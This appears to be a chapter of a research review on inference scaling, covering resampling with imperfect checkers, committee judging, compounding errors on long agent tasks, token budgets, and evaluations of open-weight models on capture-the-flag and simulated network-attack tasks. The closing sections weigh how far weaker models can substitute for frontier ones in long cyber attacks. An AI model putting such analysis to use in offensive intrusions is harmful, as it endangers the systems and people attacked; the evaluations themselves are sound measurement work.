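Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The original tests, which are fairly limited, served as the checker, and a much larger set of extra tests showed whether an accepted program was actually correct. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on one benchmark and 50 on the other.

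Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. One wrong program, which was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list, also turned fractions into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For many of the weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts could have brought them level with GPT-4o. The formula predicts a pattern like this even if the tests let through the same share of every model's wrong programs, because a weaker model has a smaller p.

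Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop making attempts. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and an accepted but wrong program as a loss, and treated computation as free. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this part of the study, because later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. With a large enough loss, it was best to make no attempts at all.

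That calculation assumes that wrong results harm the owner. If they harm other people instead, a careless owner has little reason to stop after five attempts.

The exact limits apply only to those models and tests. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limits. But people wrote the original tests, and someone with a new problem seldom has tests like these. If a model writes them instead, they may also reject correct programs, which the study's tests did not do.

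### A committee of weak judges

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that weak models can overcome this obstacle. The main experiment used GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The model made eight attempts at each task, each producing a patch (a proposed code change). The same model then chose among the patches without seeing the hidden tests that decide whether a patch is right.

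The choice has two stages. First, copies of the model each review a single patch and vote on whether it fixes the problem. Patches with no votes in favour are eliminated. Other copies then compare the remaining patches two at a time. They see each pair in both orders, and if their preference changes with the order, the comparison counts as a tie. The patch that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer.

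A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts solved 79.0%. The committee reached 76.4%, which is most of the possible gain. Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, a stronger model, had the same reported score at $1.05 per task. A slightly cheaper version of the committee scored 76.2% for $1.10. The two costs come from different set-ups, and a committee could presumably raise Claude's score as well. GPT-5.4 nano also started from a high success rate, and even a mediocre checker does well when most attempts are correct.

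Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a committee can work if the model has some chance of producing a right result and if its judges are better than chance at telling right from wrong. In the simplest case, the chance of choosing a wrong result is at most

(1 − p)^k + k² · (1 − b)^m · e^(−2rs²)

The first term is the chance that none of k attempts is right. The second is an upper bound on the chance of choosing badly. In the second term, m is the number of critics per result, b is the chance that a critic rejects a wrong result, and r is the number of votes per comparison. The judges' edge, s, is their chance of preferring the right result minus one half. The proof assumes that critics never reject a right result, although a longer version allows for some false rejections.

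The guarantee can require many votes when the edge is small. On a set of mathematics problems, the edge was about 0.40. Counting only the factor for comparisons, e^(−2rs²), 15 votes at that edge bring the chance that a right result loses to a particular wrong one below 1%. An open-weight model comparing software patches had an edge of 0.04, which requires about 1,440 votes to get below 1%.

The judges also need to be right more often than not on every pair of results. If they usually prefer the wrong patch in a particular pair, more votes make the wrong choice more likely, as in Condorcet's theorem when each voter is right less than half the time. This probably explains why extra votes soon stopped helping GPT-5.4 nano. Its score rose from 75.5% with one vote per comparison to 76.2% with three, but was 75.9% with 15.

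The results with open-weight models varied widely. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with eight attempts per task in the first five rows and five attempts in the last two. The simple rule was to choose the majority answer for mathematics problems, the patch most similar to the others for software repair, and a program that passed the public tests for programming contests.

| Task and model | One attempt | Simple rule | Committee | Coverage |
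|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
| Software repair, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 76.6 |
| Software repair, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 58.6 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| Programming contests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 81.0 |
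| Formal proofs, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 19.5 | none | 25.0 | 32.3 |

Majority voting helped on both sets of mathematics problems, unlike in Fortuna and Bertalanič's results, but judging helped more. The committee did worse than the simple rule on software repair with Gemma. The gain on formal proofs could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

On CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence that uses every word on a list, the committee lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. This was probably because the judges preferred sentences that read well to sentences that included all the words.

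Qwen3.6-27B chose better patches when it had access to the whole project. Its choices solved 69.6% of the tasks, compared with 67.0% when it judged the same patches without seeing the rest of the software.

Better judging would have prevented few of GPT-5.4 nano's failures, though, because in 89% of the tasks its committee failed, none of the eight patches was correct. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

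### Which tasks come with a reliable checker

Formal mathematics has the best checkers. In the experiment on formal proofs, Sunkaraneni and colleagues withheld the proof checker from the committee. Anyone using it would have reached the full 32.3% coverage instead of 25.0%. However, a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

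Solutions to planning puzzles with fixed rules are also easy to verify. In Blocksworld, where a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, a simple program can follow the plan and check whether it works. Using such a program to choose among five plans raised the success rate from 59.5% to 99.0%. A committee did equally well but used about six times as many tokens.

Some computer security tasks have results that are easy to check, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. A report that a program contains a flaw is harder to judge, since it may be a false alarm.

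Tests can verify most software only in part. They can show that a program handles certain cases correctly, but they provide little evidence about cases nobody thought to include. A program with a hidden bug may therefore pass the tests and be selected, which matters most when the bug could do serious damage.

For design work, an owner may be able to build a checker, as Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) did for room plans and posters in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*. Models are poor at judging layouts directly, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 write many small programs that test properties such as whether the chairs face the table. They used about ten examples labelled by a person and a larger set of unlabelled ones to estimate how much to trust each program. The combined checker scored up to seven times as high as model judges on F1, which penalises both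 accepting bad layouts and rejecting good ones. The method needs properties that a program can measure and a person who can recognise a good layout.

Legal questions, forecasts and rough estimates usually have no such checker. A forecast can eventually be compared with the outcome, but too late to help choose one. An owner without expertise has to rely on voting or model judges, and both are limited by mistakes that the models share.

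An agent with an exact checker for finished work may still have no reliable way to tell which of several half-finished attempts at a long task is worth continuing. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a partial solution can still lead to a right result can be as hard as solving the original problem, even when checking a complete solution is easy.

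## How errors compound on long tasks, and what retries can repair

A long task consists of many steps, and in the simplest case a mistake at any one of them ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance of completing all n steps is

p^n

Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

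n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance (s = 0.5) of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. When errors are rare, ln p is close to −(1 − p), where p is the per-step success rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long. For a 90% chance of finishing, the task can be only about 10 steps long for the first agent and 105 for the second.

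### Small differences per step

These two agents would look almost the same on a test of single steps. The table shows how they perform on longer tasks. Its last column uses the exchange rate for repeated attempts, assuming the owner can recognise a success.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Attempts by the weaker agent that match one by the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
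| 10 | 90% | 99% | 2 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 6 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 142 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | about 10,600 |

Repeating the whole task can therefore make up for a weaker agent on short tasks but not on long ones, even though the gap between the agents' per-step error rates stays the same.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from the same formula that tests of short tasks understate progress. To measure the effect, they gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted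 longer than smaller ones from the same family, and combining several outputs from a model did not give the same benefit as using a larger one.

Those models had to answer immediately. Models that reason first did far better in a second test, which presented all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% accuracy per step, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would explain why GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones can probably add more, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

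### Restarting the task or retrying the step

Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and the task has 100 steps. A run succeeds with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 37,600. If the agent starts over after every failure, it will need about 37,600 runs on average to get one success.

Now suppose that a perfect checker examines each step as soon as the agent finishes it, and that the agent gets up to three tries at each step. All three tries fail only once in a thousand steps, so the chance that a single run succeeds is

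(1 − 0.1³)^100 = 0.999^100 ≈ 90%

Most steps succeed the first time, so a complete run takes only about 111 tries. With these retries, the 90% agent is exactly as reliable as an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right and never retries.

It matters where the retry happens, because a restart throws away all the correct work that came before the mistake. Many tasks fall between the two extremes. If the owner can check the work only after every m steps, and the agent repeats those m steps until they pass, a task of n steps takes n / p^m steps on average. For the 90% agent and the 100-step task, this gives:

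| Steps between checks | Average number of steps to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111 |
| 10 | 287 |
| 25 | 1,393 |
| 50 | about 19,400 |
| 100 | about 3.8 million |

Checking every tenth step is almost as good as checking every step, but checking only twice is very expensive.

The number of tries needed at each step rises slowly with the length of the task. With a fourth try at each step, the 90% agent can finish a task of 1,000 steps at the same 90% success rate. An agent that gets only half of its steps right can finish 100 steps about 90% of the time if it has up to ten tries at each step. It will use two tries per step on average.

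### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied error correction at every step of a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

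The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. A fresh copy handled each move. It received the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

The system had no way to check a move against the right answer, so it used voting. Several copies proposed each move, and the first proposal to lead every other by three votes won. The system also discarded answers that were too long or misformatted, since these were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

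Meyerson and colleagues analysed the voting rule as a race between the right answer and one wrong answer. If a copy gives the right answer with probability p, that answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in a thousand moves. At that rate, requiring a lead of three votes would let a wrong move through about once in a billion moves. A model that got 10% of moves wrong would need a lead of eight votes for at least a 95% chance of completing the whole puzzle. That would take about ten votes per move instead of three, slightly more than triple the votes for a hundred times the error rate.

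The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. A task a thousand times longer costs somewhat more than a thousand times as much. Giving each copy a longer stretch raises the cost much faster, because votes must match across the whole stretch. With m moves per copy, the cost rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1). With one error per thousand moves, stretches of 1,000 moves cost nearly three times as much as single moves, and stretches of 10,000 cost about 22,000 times as much.

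Cheaper models were also the better choice for this task. Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on single moves and found that some small ones did about as well as more expensive reasoning models. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, and they used GPT-4.1 mini instead only because its provider was more reliable.

But the prompt already contained the procedure, and a short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle. The moves are also unusually uniform, and a brief description of the disks' positions gives the next copy everything it needs. The experiment shows that cheap models can carry out a known procedure of almost any length if they rarely make the same mistake, but not whether they could have found a procedure for a harder problem.

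### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

Some moves were much harder for GPT-4.1 mini than others, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows that such steps can make the method fail. It used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row and have to swap sides. With 13 checkers of each colour, this takes only 195 moves. Again, the models received the solution procedure in advance.

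OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right nearly every time but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Its typical error was to drop one checker when copying a long run of identical ones. More votes don't help on moves like these, or on any question that a model usually gets wrong. With the three-vote lead that Meyerson and colleagues used, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 checkers per side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

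The mistake is permanent because each step is isolated. The next copy receives only the faulty board, which doesn't show that a checker is missing. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. An agent with a record of the earlier moves might detect the problem, but a long record also gives it more opportunities to become confused.

The proposed solution, LEAD, is a compromise. If several copies of the model agree on a move, the system accepts it. If they disagree, copies write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chooses the disputed move by a vote across these sequences. A model that would get a difficult move wrong as the first in a sequence sometimes gets it right in the middle of one. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers per side, using about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million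 for simple voting. However, an open-weight Qwen3 model did better with simple voting on one size of puzzle.

LEAD can still fail if the first copies all vote for the same wrong move, because then it never looks ahead. On the largest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first votes to 70 to prevent this.

A simpler remedy here would be a short program that counts the checkers and rejects any board with one missing, so that the agent could try again. If the agent got the move right 30% of the time, it would need about three tries on average, whereas voting would almost always choose the wrong board. The hard moves also differed between models, so a mixture of models might get more of them right, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

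### Whether the error rate is constant

The number of steps in a real task is seldom known. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord took a good fit between this model and the data as indirect evidence that long tasks contain many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

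The data came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The half-life model assumes a constant error rate, so the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Success rates therefore fell more gradually with task length than the model predicts.

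People departed even further from a constant error rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant error rate would imply a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but that comes from halving the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

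Fergus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve for the chance of success, exp(−(t/c)^κ), where t is the length of the task and c sets the scale. If κ is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. At a value of 0.7, tasks that a model completes 80% of the time would be a fifth as long as those it completes 50% of the time, which agrees with METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis.

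That conclusion may also be too strong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a curve can't show whether the risk falls within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a constant error rate within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. It would complete 67% of one-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single half-life would expect it to complete 4% of eight-hour tasks, but it would complete 13%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The risk would appear to fall with time even though it stayed constant within every task.

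Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, which give more information than single runs, and found no clear evidence for any model that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in an older set of results, the risk seemed to rise. In a newer set, the apparent rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people doing them. The analysis assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm.

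For an owner deciding whether to restart a run, differences between tasks matter at least as much as the shape of the curve. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's calculation that a model's runs at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A restart therefore often ends the same way as the previous run.

A long task may also have fewer chances to fail than it has steps. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of a long text depends on a small number of key decisions, because earlier text largely determines the rest. If a task of 1,000 steps contained only 20 such decisions, an agent that got each of them right 99% of the time and made no other errors would succeed 82% of the time. However, the paper synthesizes other people's results, and nobody has yet measured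 all the quantities in its model on one benchmark. It also concerns tokens, and an agent's steps may behave differently.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An error can raise the chance of further errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this by editing the record of a model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put into the record, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Even very large models, which were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, became less accurate when the record contained errors.

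Earlier mistakes did not make Qwen3 models more likely to err when the models reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. For models that answered immediately, removing the earlier turns reduced this effect, but telling them to check their own work did not fully fix it. This is a reason to give a failed step to a fresh copy of the model, without the failed attempt in its context.

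Self-conditioning matters only on tasks where the agent can still recover from an error, because p^n already counts a run as a failure after its first error. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors can therefore do tasks as long as an agent that gets 99.9% right and repairs none.

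Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 agent with those of a later one and found that the later agent adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating the same action. But agents still had trouble when their surroundings gave no clear feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without an outside check and sometimes make it worse.

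Better models may repair a smaller share of their errors. In one comparison covered by the survey, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 27% of its mistakes, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected 17%. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, correction would have narrowed the gap between them from 28 points to about 20. The strongest model may have corrected a smaller share because it made only the mistakes that are hardest to find. The comparison covered just three models, all of them old.

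The survey concludes that assuming errors are independent gives a useful baseline but doesn't describe how long runs actually fail. In Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop after a mistake and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up. Averaging such runs can make an agent look mediocre when most of its runs went well and a few went very badly.

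Restarts work better against this pattern than against a slow accumulation of small errors. If a third of runs derail at random, three independent runs have a 96% chance of including at least one good one, which is easy to identify by its bank balance. The survey also describes warning signs that appear in coding agents' records before they fail, so a harness might be able to stop a bad run early. In a real business, however, the derailed runs would have lost money.

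### What retries cannot repair

Retrying each step helps much less if the checker sometimes accepts a wrong result. In the example with 100 steps, 90% accuracy and three tries, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong steps reduces the chance of a correct run from 90% to 53%, because its errors compound just as the agent's do. For many steps, such as choosing the structure of a program or deciding which lead to follow in an investigation, nobody can tell at the time whether the choice was right. A mistake then shows up much later, and the agent has to redo everything that depended on it.

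Actions that cannot be undone have the same effect. If 5% of the agent's errors are irreversible, the chance of success in the example also falls to 53%, even with a perfect checker. An agent working on a copy of a software project can restore an earlier version, but it can't take back an email or a payment, or make a defender forget an alarm. Irreversible actions like these have to be checked beforehand. In the Towers of Hanoi voting system, for example, the copies agreed on each move before making it. Checking first helps only if the agent can recognise in advance which actions are irreversible.

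Finally, an owner can divide the work into steps only if someone knows what the steps are. If a weak agent finds a workable plan in 20% of its attempts, it will succeed at most 20% of the time, even if it executes every plan perfectly. Trying several plans can raise that figure if a final check can identify a success. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents propose and vote on ways to split up a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be suitably divided into small steps, or whether finding the division would take too much computation.

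## Longer runs and larger token budgets

Someone who can't divide a task into small steps can still let one agent work on it for longer. Whether this helps a weaker agent catch up depends on how it uses the extra tokens and whether a frontier agent would gain more from them.

### How an agent uses a longer run

An agent with a larger token budget can explore more, such as by reading more of a software project's files or trying several ways into a network before it settles on one. It can also revise its work after feedback. A coding agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, changes the program and runs the tests again, and each round uses more tokens.

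Memory limits how long an agent can keep working. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long runs exceed this limit many times over. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier work when the window starts to fill up, and the harness replaces the old text with the summary. The agent can carry on, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out. It may retry an approach that has already failed, or build on an early mistake that the summary records as a fact.

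Token budgets are easy to misread because they usually count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the model rereads the agent's whole context each time the harness calls it. If the context averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 10 million tokens allows about 100 calls.

### AISI's test of larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, systematically tested how much a larger budget helps. Their main experiment used Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple harness, which compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens.

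The models attempted five benchmarks. TerminalBench sets tasks on a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Pro asks for changes to real software projects, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam asks expert-level questions from many subjects, and HealthBench grades medical advice against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results on two cyber tests, which came from a partly different set of models. Ten models had attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks, where the agent must find a piece of text hidden in an insecure system, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five had attempted The Last Ones, the simulated network attack on which Kimi K3 later succeeded once in ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

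On the five main benchmarks, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, the harness reported whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Each model did five runs of each task in each condition.

The table shows the six models' average gain in success rate between the budget that other evaluators typically use and the much larger one in this study. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

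| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

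The small gain on TerminalBench understates the benefit of extra tokens, because the tested budget was only about a third larger than the typical one. Relative to the increase in budget, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath. Scores on HealthBench rose almost not at all with more than 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems, with a reported margin of plus or minus 11 points.

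These success rates are a form of coverage, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues credited only one submission per run, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. An owner without a checker would get less from a long run than the table suggests.

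### What a plateau means

A curve of success against tokens shows the share of runs that have succeeded within a given number of tokens. It can't fall, because a run that has succeeded still counts as a success at every larger number of tokens. When the curve levels off, this seems to mean that the agent has solved everything it can and that more tokens would not help.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as having plateaued if, at the end of the budget, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. All six models plateaued on HealthBench, within the typical 16,000 tokens, and none did on TerminalBench. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones mostly kept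 improving.

The rule is very sensitive on small benchmarks. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five runs on each, one extra success adds 1.7 percentage points, so one late success is enough to change the result from a plateau to continued growth.

Models can also plateau for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Mythos Preview) both levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the skill to get further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

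The test harness can itself cause a plateau by stopping the agent after a fixed number of turns or a fixed time, allowing only one submission, or handling the context badly. McFadyen and colleagues' harness ended a run when a separate model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. When agents got no feedback, at least 92% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used up the whole budget. Most of the agents that levelled off had therefore started repeating themselves long before they ran out of tokens. A harness that pushed them to try a different approach might have improved their results.

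Allowing agents to submit more than once raised success on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all of the gain came within the first three or four submissions. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points when the harness reported whether the agent was right and 9 points when it didn't. The study excluded multiple-choice questions, on which an agent could have tried every option. But someone with a new expert question rarely has a known answer against which to check the agent's submissions.

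### What newer models do better

McFadyen and colleagues also asked why newer models score higher when all models have large token budgets. They separated improvements in reach, reliability and efficiency (solving the same tasks with fewer tokens). A task counted as within a model's reach if it solved the task in at least two runs.

Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the fitted chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and under 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first three, the growth was largest on the harder tasks.

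Newer models were also more reliable on tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. The newest model wrote about 40% as many tokens as the oldest on capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, but token use showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

The growth in reach counts against substitution, since more runs can't make up for it. However, the study's definition overstates how many tasks are out of reach. A model that solves a task in 10% of its runs would, about three times out of four, solve it fewer than twice in ten runs, so the task would usually count as beyond its reach. An owner who paid for fifty runs would almost certainly get it solved.

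The oldest and newest models are ten months apart in the main experiment and twelve months apart in the capture-the-flag results. Most estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind the frontier. If progress was steady, the difference in reach between a lagging model and the frontier would be roughly half of what the study found.

### One long run or ten short ones

Someone with a fixed token budget can use it all on one run or divide it among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth each. They reused recorded runs and ignored any success that came after a run had used up its share. The table gives average success rates at the largest budget tested, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it.

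| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten short runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten short runs did better on every benchmark, but the margin varied widely. An agent answering a question can reach its first answer quickly and tends to repeat it afterwards, so starting over helps more than extra time. An agent working on a software project has to spend many tokens exploring the project before it can solve anything, and each of the ten runs has to repeat that exploration. On SWE-Bench Pro, the short runs did better only when each had more than 2 million tokens.

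Newer models gained less than older ones from dividing the token budget into short runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models solved more problems with one long run than with ten short ones, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Each benchmark's trend is weak evidence because it rests on only six models. The strongest trend, on TerminalBench, has a correlation of −0.73 between release date and gain, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about 6% of the time. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because a model that already solves most tasks in one run has little left to gain.

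This pattern favours substitution. If older models recover more through fresh starts than newer ones do, giving both sides ten runs narrows the gap between them, and comparing single long runs shows the older model at its weakest relative to the newer one. But the effect is small on software and command-line tasks, where ten short runs raised the average by 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. The owner still had to find out which of the ten runs had succeeded.

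The study compares older and newer models, all of them closed, so its results apply to open-weight models only by analogy. An open-weight model that matches an older closed model on average may still have different strengths and may make worse use of a long run.

### How far open-weight models get on long cyber tasks

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It estimated that the two models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

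The short tasks cover individual skills, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI raised the limit twentyfold, to 50 million tokens, and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones, so the gap on short tasks did not change.

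Both models did worse on The Last Ones, where AISI gave each ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of 32 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models on cyber tasks when it was released. DeepSeek's lag on the long task must therefore be more than seven months, so AISI's range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek.

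An owner hoping to substitute weaker agents should worry most about the difference between short and long tasks. A lagging agent that matches a frontier agent on each separate skill may still fail to combine those skills over a long attack. In *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the result as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. That explanation is possible, but Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, and small differences in accuracy per step could produce the same pattern by compounding over a long task.

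AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, though its other networks gave broadly similar results. It also made no special effort to adapt its harness to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI couldn't identify the cause of GLM-5.2's stall, so it is unclear what would help. If the agent lacks a skill, it needs a better model or a new tool, but if it loses track of its plan, better summaries or a harness that keeps a list of leads might get it past step 11.

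Later open-weight models have got further. In UK AISI and CAISI's assessment, Kimi K3 got well past step 11 on average but remained far behind the leading American models. The lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in general is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

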